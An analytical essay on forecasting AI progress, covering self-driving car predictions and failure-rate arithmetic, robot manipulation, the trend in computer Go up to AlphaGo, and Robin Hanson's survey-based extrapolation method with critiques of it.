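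### Forecasts about driving

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, which asked what computers could take over from people. They gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task computers could not be expected to do. A driver has to judge the speed of approaching cars, guess what their drivers intend and watch for pedestrians. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce this behavior.

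In March 2004, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best covered about seven of the 142 miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. In November 2007, six finished a race through the streets of a disused air base, sharing the road with one another and with cars driven by people. In the qualifying rounds, they had to turn left across moving traffic.

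Within four years, robots were performing the manoeuvre that Levy and Murnane had chosen. But the 2007 course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Google hired several of the leading engineers and started its own project in 2009, and promises with target dates followed.

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Selected families in Phoenix got rides in 2017, with a safety driver. Driverless rides opened to the public there in 2020. |
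| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022. |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021. |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the deadline. |
| General Motors, 2017 | Robotaxis in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. GM stopped funding the service in 2024. |
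| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis the following year | Tesla opened a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car. |

Brin came closest. Most of these people ran companies that needed investors, so their public statements may have been more hopeful than their private estimates. But companies spent billions of dollars on the technology, which suggests many of them believed something similar.

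Levy and Murnane had picked a hard manoeuvre, the left turn. In 2018, people living near the Phoenix base of Waymo, formerly Google's project, complained that its vans hesitated when making one. Like Bar-Hillel, Levy and Murnane correctly saw that nobody would write down all the rules, but they mistakenly assumed that a machine would need someone to do so.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Here, a failure is any moment when a self-driving car would crash or get stuck without human help. Suppose one car fails once every 1,000 miles on average and another once every 1,000,000. If failures occur at random, the chance of completing a trip of m miles without one is e^(−m/M), where M is the average number of miles between failures.

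| Distance driven | No failure, one per 1,000 miles | No failure, one per 1,000,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 99% | 99.999% |
| 100 miles | 90% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 miles | 37% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 miles | 0.005% | 99% |

A journalist on a ten-mile test ride will almost certainly see no difference between a car that fails about once every 1,000 miles and one that fails about once every million miles. An owner who drives 13,000 miles a year would have about 13 failures a year in the first car and one every 77 years in the second.

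Most of the work in building a self-driving car is in getting from one failure per 1,000 miles to one per 1,000,000, because the remaining failures have so many causes. In a simple model, difficult situations come in numbered kinds, and kind n occurs once every 10 × n² miles. The first kind occurs every 10 miles and the hundredth every 100,000. If engineers fix the kinds in order, they reach one failure per 1,000 miles after about 100 kinds, but they have to fix about 100,000 to reach one per 1,000,000. These numbers are invented, and a system that learns can fix many kinds at once, so fixing a thousand times as many may not take a thousand times the effort. The example still shows how a car can drive nearly every mile without failing when it can handle only a small fraction of the kinds of situations it will eventually meet.

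Evidence becomes scarcer as the car improves. A hundred test cars that each drive 100 miles a day will together produce ten failures a day if they fail once every 1,000 miles, but only one every 100 days if they fail once every million miles. Simulation helps, but only with situations that someone has thought of or recorded.

*The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay, adds that engineers discover these situations in sequence. They cannot see how a car handles windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, or how it handles a fire scene until it no longer stops for rubbish. Its author knew of nobody who had predicted that people would disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and one Cruise car drove into wet concrete. The essay concludes that estimates based on current capabilities are always likely to be optimistic. This argument fits driving well, but "always" is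 too strong, because extrapolating the ImageNet trend in early 2012 would have given too pessimistic an estimate.

Extrapolating the failure rate would have given a better forecast. Google's test drivers in California took over about once every 1,200 miles in 2015, and Waymo's about once every 30,000 miles in 2020. If that 25-fold improvement in five years had continued, the interval would have reached 1,000,000 miles in about 2026. The measure is crude, because the company decided which takeovers to report and many did not prevent a crash. Still, anyone who had done this calculation would have doubted that there would be a million robotaxis in 2020, but would not have given up on the technology.

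### Driverless services and their safety record

In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, with nobody in the driver's seat. Baidu, its largest Chinese counterpart, reported about 250,000 a week in autumn 2025. These services cover selected areas, and remote staff advise the cars in ambiguous situations. They are therefore closer to the ride services Ford and Lyft promised in 2016 than to the car Musk promised, which was supposed to drive itself across the country.

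Waymo reported that over 127 million driverless miles, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. This is strong evidence, although the analysis is the company's own. 127 million miles is still too few to compare death rates. American drivers have about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so Waymo's cars would be expected to have only one or two over that distance even if they were no safer than average.

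Unusual situations still cause trouble. In late 2025 Austin's school district reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and the company recalled its software to correct the fault. In December a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they often requested confirmation from remote staff first. So many requests came at once that replies were slow and cars blocked junctions. The formula above assumes that failures are independent, but in this case hundreds of cars met the same problem on the same evening.

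### Handling objects

Robots that pick things up have made slower progress than self-driving cars, although their mistakes are much less dangerous. Part of the difficulty is perception. A camera records only the near side of an object and doesn't directly measure its weight, stiffness or grip. Cloth is especially difficult because it can crumple in countless ways, and the folds hide most of it.

Even Moravec was too optimistic about robots. In 1991 he expected the first general-purpose robots between about 2000 and 2010, and thought some would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. He estimated that they would need a billion operations a second. Ordinary computers reached that speed around 2000, on schedule, but the methods such robots needed had not been developed. The household robot people bought was the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that at first navigated largely by bumping into furniture.

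In 2010, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded all 50 towels it was given, but took more than 20 minutes per towel. It turned each one in front of its cameras until it found the corners. A forecast based only on that success rate would have wrongly treated towel folding as solved. Seven Dreamers, a Japanese company that spent years developing a wardrobe-sized folding machine, went bankrupt in 2019 before it could launch the product.

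Progress has been quicker since developers began adapting models trained on images and text to control robot arms. In October 2024 the American company Physical Intelligence showed a robot taking clothes out of a dryer and folding them. In November 2025 it reported that a newer version had folded unfamiliar garments for more than two hours without interruption in a home it had not seen before. Amazon said in May 2025 that a warehouse robot with a sense of touch could handle about three-quarters of the types of item the company stocks.

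The pessimists therefore held out longer on handling objects than on naming them in photographs, but their position is weakening. It is hard to judge by how much from demonstrations, for the same reason as with cars. If Physical Intelligence's robot folded a garment every two minutes, it finished about 60. A robot that failed on one garment in 50 would have a 30% chance of folding that many without a failure. That failure rate may be good enough for laundry, because the owner can refold a shirt. A robot that also carries hot pans past children will need a failure rate much closer to a self-driving car's.

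## Computer Go: expert judgement against a measured trend

Go is an ancient Chinese board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 lines by 19. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and removes any group of enemy stones they completely enclose. When Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, the best Go programs still lost to moderately good amateurs. Several well-informed people thought the gap would take a very long time to close, although the results of games between programs and people already showed a rough trend.

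### Why the chess methods failed

A chess program looks ahead through moves and replies and scores the positions it reaches. Both steps are harder in Go. A typical Go position allows about 250 moves, compared with 35 in chess, according to Big Think. Even if a Go program skips lines of play as chess programs do, a computer 1,000 times faster lets it look only two or three turns further ahead, compared with about four in chess.

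Scoring positions was the bigger obstacle. A chess program can get a rough score by adding up the values of the pieces, because a queen is nearly always worth more than a pawn. Go stones are all alike, and the value of each depends on whether its group will survive, which may not become clear for another hundred moves. Cazenave, a computer scientist who surveyed the field, wrote that the standard game-playing methods were very useful to Go programs but could not produce a strong one. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors had little effect on how well programs played from about 2000 to 2006.

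### A hundred years, or ten

In July 1997 the *New York Times* published an article on why people would remain the champions at Go for a long time. In it, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, said a computer might need a hundred years to beat humans, "maybe even longer". He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of learning the game. In a 2016 piece reprinted by Deccan Herald, the same writer called this the prevailing wisdom.

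Not everyone agreed. A month after the article, Finney (1997) reported in *Re: Computers and games* that players of an online betting game put the chance of a computer Go champion before 2020 at about 60%.

Forecasters could also extrapolate from past results. In Go, the weaker player can take a handicap by placing extra stones before the opponent's first move, and each stone is worth roughly one amateur grade. A Taiwanese foundation offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players with a given handicap. Computer-go.info, a website that lists games between programs and people, shows a program winning with 17 stones in 1991 and another with 13 in 1995, an improvement of one stone a year.

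Under the website's conversion rules, a 13-stone handicap is worth 12½ stones, and the top professionals are about 3 stones stronger than the young players. The remaining gap was therefore roughly 15½ stones, so at one stone a year a program would have caught up with the best professionals in about 2011. That date was about five years too early, a much smaller error than Hut's hundred years, which was about eighty years too late.

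The line became less convincing when no program won the next prize, for a nine-stone handicap, in 1998, 1999 or 2000. In 1997, John Tromp, a computer scientist and amateur player, had bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won the bet in the last days of December 2010 by beating the program The Many Faces of Go 4–0. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) describes a second match, in January 2012, which Tromp lost 3–1 to the program Zen.

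In 2014 *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, a leading Go program, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, and added that he did not like to make predictions.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Coulom himself had helped to end the earlier stall. In 2006 he and others developed Monte Carlo tree search, which avoids the scoring problem by playing games to the end, where anyone can count who has won. The program repeats four steps thousands of times before each move:

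1. It follows promising moves through the positions it has already examined.
2. When it runs out of examined positions, it adds a new one.
3. From there it plays the game to the end with random or partly random moves, which is called a playout.
4. It records who won and updates the results for every move along the path.

It then plays the move it has tried most often. To decide which move to follow in the first step, a common version picks the one with the highest value of

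w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w the number of those playouts it won, N the total number of playouts from the position and c a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the program has hardly tried. Suppose that after 100 playouts one move has won 48 out of 80 and another 10 out of 20. With c = 1 the first scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and the second 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the program tries the second again, in case its poor record is bad luck.

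The search can therefore go deep along a good line without first finishing every shallower one, as *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* explains. Faster computers improve its estimates by running more playouts, which can be split among many processors. The best programs also used hand-written knowledge of Go to make their playouts more realistic.

### One stone a year

Progress was soon easy to see on KGS, a website where people and programs play each other for ratings. Amateur ranks count down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan. The program Zen reached 1 dan there in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. In the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), one player recalled that many had expected programs to stall after reaching the dan ranks.

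Programs also needed smaller handicaps to beat professionals, who have a separate dan scale that goes up to 9. These are some of the wins on computer-go.info's list:

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 stones |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 stones |
| July 2010 | Zen | Ping-Chiang Chou, 4 dan | 6 stones |
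| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 stones |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | 4 stones |

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected these and other records and found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. She estimated that faster hardware accounted for around half of the improvement.

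The records are only a rough measure of the programs' strength, because most of the wins in the table are single games and a program could win only at the handicaps that organisers offered. Professionals also keep their rank for life. Takemiya was 61 when he lost to Zen, so the best players of 2012 were probably more than four stones stronger than Zen. The table also shows no improvement between March 2012 and March 2015.

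### AlphaGo

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players on KGS, then improved it through self-play, in which it played other versions of itself and training reinforced the moves that led to wins. The value network, which DeepMind trained on games of self-play, estimates the chance of winning from a given position.

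The networks addressed the two difficulties that had made the chess methods fail at Go. The policy network directed the search towards a few plausible moves out of 250. The value network gave an immediate score for a position, which AlphaGo averaged with the result of a playout.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none without a handicap. Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the result in *AlphaGo* on 27 January 2016. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

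Fan was a 2-dan professional. On computer-go.info's scale, he was a little over two stones weaker than a 9-dan professional and about one stone stronger than the level Zen had shown in 2012. A program on Grace's trend line could therefore have beaten him, although the 5–0 score suggests that AlphaGo was stronger than the trend predicted. The win over Lee is the better test of whether the trend had broken.

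### Method and hardware

The day before the match with Lee, Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that hardware explained much of AlphaGo's lead. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo had an Elo rating of about 2,200, which he thought only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen. With 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, it rated well over 3,000. A lead of 800 points means winning about 99% of games. Extra hardware alone took the same program from amateur to professional strength.

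But earlier programs had plenty of hardware too. In 2008, MoGo ran on a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores and still needed a nine-stone handicap against a professional. In 2012, Zen needed only four stones, running on four PCs with 22 cores in total. Better programming must explain most of that improvement. Grace also found that each doubling of computing power gave Monte Carlo programs a smaller gain than the last.

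AlphaGo's networks were also an advance. With the tree search switched off, they still played at about the level of the best existing programs, a result Brundage considered one of the most interesting. The improvement doesn't divide neatly between method and hardware, because the networks made hundreds of graphics chips so useful.

DeepMind also put far more effort into Go. Brundage put its team at 15 to 20 people, whereas individuals or pairs had written most of the leading programs, including Zen and Crazy Stone. Anyone who extended the old trend assumed that small teams would keep using modest computers. That assumption about inputs was wrong, and it made the forecast too pessimistic.

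Before the match, Brundage made his own projection. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware at two seconds per move, and he extended the resulting line to about five minutes per move, closer to the pace of the match against Lee. The line reached a rating of roughly 3,500, about Lee's level. He noted that DeepMind was also improving the program itself, and concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning.

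### How far ahead of the line?

The date when the trend reaches the level of the best professionals depends on when one extrapolates and how fast one estimates programs were improving. The calculations below count a four-stone handicap as 3½ stones, as computer-go.info does.

| Line drawn from | Assumed rate | Level with the best professionals |
|---|---|---|
| November 1995 | 1 stone a year | mid-2011 |
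| March 2012 | 1.4 stones a year, the rate since August 2008 | autumn 2014 |
| March 2012 | 1 stone a year, Grace's long-run rate | September 2015 |
| March 2015 | 1 stone a year | September 2018 |
| March 2015 | 0.76 stones a year, the rate since August 2008 | late 2019 |

AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016, six months later than the long-run rate implied in 2012, but two and a half to three and a half years earlier than the lines from 2015. If the best professionals were a stone further ahead than Takemiya and Cho, every projected date would be roughly a year later. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) instead dates top human-level play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. That dating would make AlphaGo about a year less early.

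The win could therefore have been projected. Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extrapolated the trend in 2011 and expected programs to overtake people in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. In early 2015 the games researcher Michael Bowling told Brundage that it would take five years at most. Brundage thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule, and the dates in the table support him.

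A forecast based only on 2012 to 2015 would have been much less accurate, because it would have rested on two wins at the same four-stone handicap, which show no improvement. Coulom's estimate of ten years implied progress of about 0.35 stones a year, slower than in the previous three decades but faster than in the previous two years. The long trend was the better guide partly because it included a change of method, from hand-written knowledge to Monte Carlo search, whereas the recent slowdown mostly reflected one method running out of easy improvements.

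Coulom also spoke before the evidence for neural networks appeared. Later in 2014, two teams independently trained networks to choose Go moves, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. One network beat GNU Go, an older program, in 86% of games without looking ahead. A forecaster who noticed this could reasonably have predicted an earlier date. By January 2016, before DeepMind announced its result, an experimental version of Zen with neural networks had briefly reached 7 dan on KGS. In July 2017, Zen twice beat a 9-dan professional without a handicap, although by then its developers could read how AlphaGo worked.

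Hut's and Coulom's predictions do not prove that experts in general were wrong. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go, and it is easy to find quotations that make a surprise look bigger than it was.

### Losing to strange moves

Some people had expected a strong Go program to reveal how human intuition works. In 2002 the chess news site ChessBase quoted David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, as saying that writing a strong Go program would teach programmers more about making computers think like people than writing a strong chess program would. But ChessBase thought a brute-force solution was far more likely to come first. AlphaGo was in between, since it learned patterns from human games but also searched enormous numbers of positions.

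Later research found a weakness that a human expert would not have. From 2022, researchers trained programs to beat KataGo, a freely available program that uses similar methods and is stronger than any professional in ordinary play. The attacking programs won most of their games with strange strategies, although they otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat them. In the best-known strategy, the attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and slowly surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late. A strong amateur learned to do this without a computer's help.

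Older programs had a cruder version of the same problem. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur who had spent many games studying HandTalk's mistakes, beat the program after giving it a handicap of at least 17 stones. Ratings measure how a program does against opponents who play normally. The trend in ratings correctly indicated that programs would soon beat the best of those opponents, but not how they would do against someone looking for positions they had never learned to handle.

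## Asking researchers what fraction of the way their field has come

Go players could measure programs in handicap stones, but most areas of AI have no such scale. The economist Robin Hanson instead asks people who have worked in a subfield for at least twenty years how far it has come in that time, as a fraction of the distance from where it started to human ability. He then assumes that progress will continue at the same average pace.

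Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he recounts that the most impressive system at a 2012 conference he attended on uncertainty in AI wrote sentences describing short videos. Judges rated 26.7% of the descriptions as true, and only 7.9% as picking out an event that mattered. He thought this was good work on a very hard problem. But he guessed that the areas he knew best, those based on probability, had come only 5–10% of the way to human abilities in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with twenty years' experience roughly agreed.

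### The formula and the answers

If a subfield covers a fraction f of the distance in n years, the whole distance takes n/f years, and n of them have already passed:

years left = n/f − n

If a field has come 5% of the way in 20 years, the rest will take 20/0.05 − 20 = 380 years at the same pace. An answer of 10% gives 180 years, and 20% gives 80. Hanson concluded that at least a century probably remained, and perhaps a great many centuries. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and answering 10% instead of 5% shortens the forecast by 200 years.

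The choice of period matters too. Hanson remarked that progress in his area had arguably slowed over thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning was such a big advance. A twenty-year window ending in 2012 leaves that book out.

Over the next five years Hanson put the question to other researchers he met at talks and workshops. The last column shows the results of applying the formula to their answers.

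| Year | Person | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few conference attendees | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | None noticeable | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticeable | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticeable | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer | Over 1,980 |
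| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Peter Norvig | Speech recognition and translation | From "not usable to usable" | No answer | – |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early stages of human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
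| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer | 0 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
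| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer | Over 3,980 |

The *Hanson AI Expert Survey* from AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, describes Norvig's reply as hard to fit into this scheme. Other replies conflict. Faltings and Kautz thought programs had matched people two decades earlier at constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that obey a set of rules, as in drawing up a timetable. Rossi put progress in constraint reasoning, a closely related area, at 10% and slowing. The three may have had different tasks in mind or compared the programs with different people, since "human level" could refer to an ordinary adult or a specialist.

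Four people reported acceleration, all in 2014 or later. Three of them also said when it began, and their answers put the start between 2011 and 2013, about when deep learning started winning contests. The formula doesn't reflect this acceleration because it averages progress over the whole twenty years. Suppose that six of the ten percentage points Kautz reported for language had come in the last five years. At that pace of 1.2 points a year, the remaining 90 would take 75 years instead of the 180 the formula gives.

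### Why Hanson doesn't ask for a date

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), Hanson acknowledged that researchers usually say forty or fifty years when asked directly when human-level AI will arrive. He distrusts these answers because they change with the question's wording. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2017) gives an example from a 2016 survey, in which researchers on average gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2062, but at every occupation only by 2139.

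Hanson's explanation comes from psychology. When people think about something distant and abstract, they rely on simple theories and overlook the messy details they would notice in something close to them. For example, someone may feel sure they will have a happy marriage one day but unsure whether their current relationship will go well next week. Hanson argues that a researcher who has spent twenty years on a problem similarly remembers all the obstacles that nobody has overcome. Slate Star Codex suggests this may also be why AI researchers expected their own job to be among the last that machines take over.

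Hanson also has personal reasons to distrust first impressions. He gave up a physics doctorate in about 1983 after reading about new AI demonstrations. In *This Time Isn't Different*, he argues that people have repeatedly expected machines to put everyone out of work, and that most earlier booms also had cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data.

But knowing the obstacles well does not make someone a good judge of how long they will last. Bar-Hillel and Karpathy both described the obstacles in their fields well but were too pessimistic about them.

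Hanson told AI Impacts that the method works only while a field stays in a "similar regime", with much the same problems, tools, people and incentives. He thought it reasonable to assume this by default because most innovation comes in small steps. As evidence, he pointed out that the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and that the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose quite smoothly. He accepted that AlphaGo was a jump, but thought it no more unusual than other jumps in the previous seventy years of computing.

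Human-level AI is more likely to arrive surprisingly early if progress comes in large steps. If it arrived in a single leap, on average two centuries away, the chance would be about 1 in 200 every year, including next year. If it requires thousands of small advances, it will probably take close to two centuries. Citations are only weak evidence that progress comes in small advances, because they show how credit is spread among papers, and one paper can change what programs can do far more than its share of citations suggests.

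Hanson also asks about each subfield as people defined it twenty years earlier. Otherwise, he says, respondents could define subfields in hindsight around whatever had gone well. In 2016, for example, someone could have named "neural networks for Go" as a subfield and reported almost complete success. But his rule also leaves out any new subfield that turns out to matter.

### 372 years or 36

The 2016 survey included a version of Hanson's question, asking researchers how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the way to human-level performance it had come in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates from the answers with Hanson's formula, counting from 2020. The calculation assumes that human-level AI (HLAI) will arrive when the median subfield reaches human level.

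| Whose answers | Number | Median years left from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years in the area | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years in the area | 8 | 142 | 2162 |

The figure of 372 years comes from a 5% answer given in 2012, which implied 380 years, eight of which had passed by 2020. AI Impacts left out four of the 111 answers in the 2016 survey because those respondents put progress at 100% or more.

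Hanson suggested that AI Impacts filter the answers by experience, because he had asked only people with twenty years in their field. This filtering closes part of the gap, though eight answers are too few to support a firm conclusion. The choice of subfields may explain part of the remaining difference, since the 2016 survey covered only machine learning researchers and included nobody from knowledge representation or analogical reasoning.

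AI Impacts offers two explanations for why researchers with more experience give longer estimates. The first is that most progress may be recent, so veterans average in slow years that newcomers never saw. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. The second explanation is that newcomers may overrate the advances they have seen. The first explanation favours the shorter estimates if the acceleration lasts, and the longer ones if it was temporary.

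The formula itself may also explain why the older group's forecasts are longer. A researcher with five years' experience gets the younger group's median of 24 years by answering 15%, and one with twenty years' experience gets the oldest group's 142 by answering 12%. People may answer "somewhere above ten percent" however long they have been in the field. Because the formula multiplies by n, it would then turn the same vague impression into a forecast several times longer for the veterans.

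Another oddity is that people who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied a median of 32 years, while those who named narrower areas implied 44. If machine learning as a whole reaches human level at everything it covers, its parts should already have done so.

When asked directly, respondents gave a median of 40 years from 2016, which is also 2056. This agreement is less reassuring because other wordings of the direct question produced different dates.

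Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already listed reasons why Hanson's answers and the usual forecasts might disagree. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which would be a reason to trust Hanson's answers more. His sample might have happened to cover slow subfields, or his conversational approach might have encouraged people to agree with him. A few fast-moving subfields might be enough to produce human-level AI. Or both questions might be so difficult that the answers are meaningless.

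### Years of growing inputs

Mark Xu made the most detailed objection to the method, based on interviews with Carl Shulman. It concerns how the field's inputs changed over the twenty years that respondents looked back on.

Xu begins with an example about savings. One dollar growing at 10% a year becomes $1 billion after about 217 years, which is a tenth of the way to $10 billion. Hanson's formula, with n = 217 and f = 0.1, gives 1,953 more years, but the saver needs only about 24, because the sum grows by more each year. The logarithm of the sum rises by the same amount each year, so measuring distance by the logarithm solves the problem. On that scale, $10 is a tenth of the way from $1 to $10 billion. Reaching $10 takes about 24 years, and multiplying that by ten gives the correct total of about 241.

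AI's inputs grew in a similar way. The computing power available to researchers rose perhaps a thousandfold in twenty years. If a subfield advanced 5% in that time, extrapolating at the same pace assumes that such growth continues for centuries. Xu and Shulman calculated how much computing power would grow over 372 more years. They assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows tenfold every 7.7 years, which multiplies it by about 10⁴⁸. They also assumed that the largest budget grows with the world economy, at 3.5% a year, which adds a factor of about 10⁵. Together these give 10⁵³ times as much computing power for a single training run. They left out the rise in AI's share of spending, which would have made the figure larger.

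OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10²³ calculations to train, so the implied total is 10⁷⁶. Xu and Shulman think this is far more than evolution needed to produce human intelligence, so they conclude that something must be wrong with the straight-line extrapolation. They acknowledge that it also runs past physical limits. The 142-year estimate implies 10⁴³ calculations, which they call more arguable but still extremely high. Even the estimates of about 35 years have a similar problem, because spending on the largest models cannot keep growing as fast as it had.

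They think most of a field's apparent progress comes near the end. Chimpanzees appeared more than 99% of the way through the time evolution took to produce humans, and our brains are less than ten times larger than theirs. Yet few people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as 90% of the way to human level. If a subfield is at 5% and its progress doubles every ten years, it needs 4.3 more doublings to reach 100%, which would take 43 years, while the formula gives 380.

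The difficulty is that Hanson's early respondents said they saw no acceleration. Grace had suggested that people might think of progress as steady exponential growth and not call that acceleration, but this is a guess, because nobody asked them.

Another reply is that computing power may not be the bottleneck. If nobody knows how to build a human-level system even with unlimited computing, progress depends on new ideas, and we can't use the figure of 10⁵³ to estimate how long they will take. Ho and colleagues' estimate that better algorithms alone would sustain a little over half of recent progress gives this reply some support. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also take computing power. Hanson can't easily use this reply, because he has suggested that limited hardware keeps people from exploring many decent ideas for algorithms.

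Xu and Shulman argue convincingly against a forecast of several centuries. Their argument is much less helpful for estimating the right date, because they do not establish how sharply progress speeds up near the end.

### Hanson's later views

In 2019 Hanson still expected human-level AI to be at least a century away. After GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E came out, he put his median at about 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* and was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years. That median is more than two centuries earlier than the 2392 computed from his sample. His main reason was now that the world pays far more for human workers than for AI, and that AI's share had been rising very slowly.

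In a July 2024 debate, excerpted in *Robin Hanson AI x-risk debate highlights and analysis*, Hanson said the measure he cares about most is the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people. He agreed that people might still be better at some jobs in 2100. The share of jobs is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, but it lags behind what programs can do because companies take time to adopt new technology.

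A lost bet also counts against Robin Hanson. He bet that OpenAI's GPT models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, and he lost, according to the outcome of the Metaculus forecasting question *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language* (2020).

He has also come to stress inputs. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, and that innovation will slow to a stop as falling birth rates shrink the population. He calculates that if the economy starts shrinking in thirty years and then halves every sixty, about 73 years' worth of innovation at the present trend remains. He thinks it will be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI with that much innovation. On this account, time alone brings no progress, which is close to Xu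 and Shulman's starting point.

### How the estimates have aged

Enough time has passed to compare some of the answers with what programs can do now. The third column shows where each subfield would be in 2026 if it had continued at its earlier pace.

| Subfield | Answer | Position in 2026 at the same pace | Human level by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (Cardie) | 20% in 2013 | 33% | 2093 |
| Language (Kautz) | 10% in 2016 | 15% | 2196 |
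| Knowledge representation (Shanahan) | 10% in 2012 | 17% | 2192 |
| Analogical reasoning (Mitchell) | 5% in 2012 | 8.5% | 2392 |
| Robotic grasping (Dollar) | under 1% in 2014 | under 1.6% | after 3994 |

The extrapolations for language have clearly failed, although nobody can say exactly what a third of the way to human language ability would look like. The best programs now rival professional translators on everyday texts in many language pairs. In 2014 Norvig thought programs still had far to go on deeper question answering, but language models now routinely answer open questions about long documents. They still make mistakes that a careful reader would not, so they have not fully matched human ability. Kautz had noticed that progress was accelerating, and his remark was a better guide than the formula.

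Knowledge representation is harder to judge. In 1992 it meant designing formal notations in which a program could store facts and reason from them, as in Cyc. Shanahan's 10% may have been fair for that work, and later progress on it may well have been just as slow. But language models learned everyday knowledge from text without any such notation, and by late 2025 the best of them scored not far below people on SimpleBench. Hanson's rule kept the goal fixed, but his respondents could judge progress only from their experience with the methods of their time.

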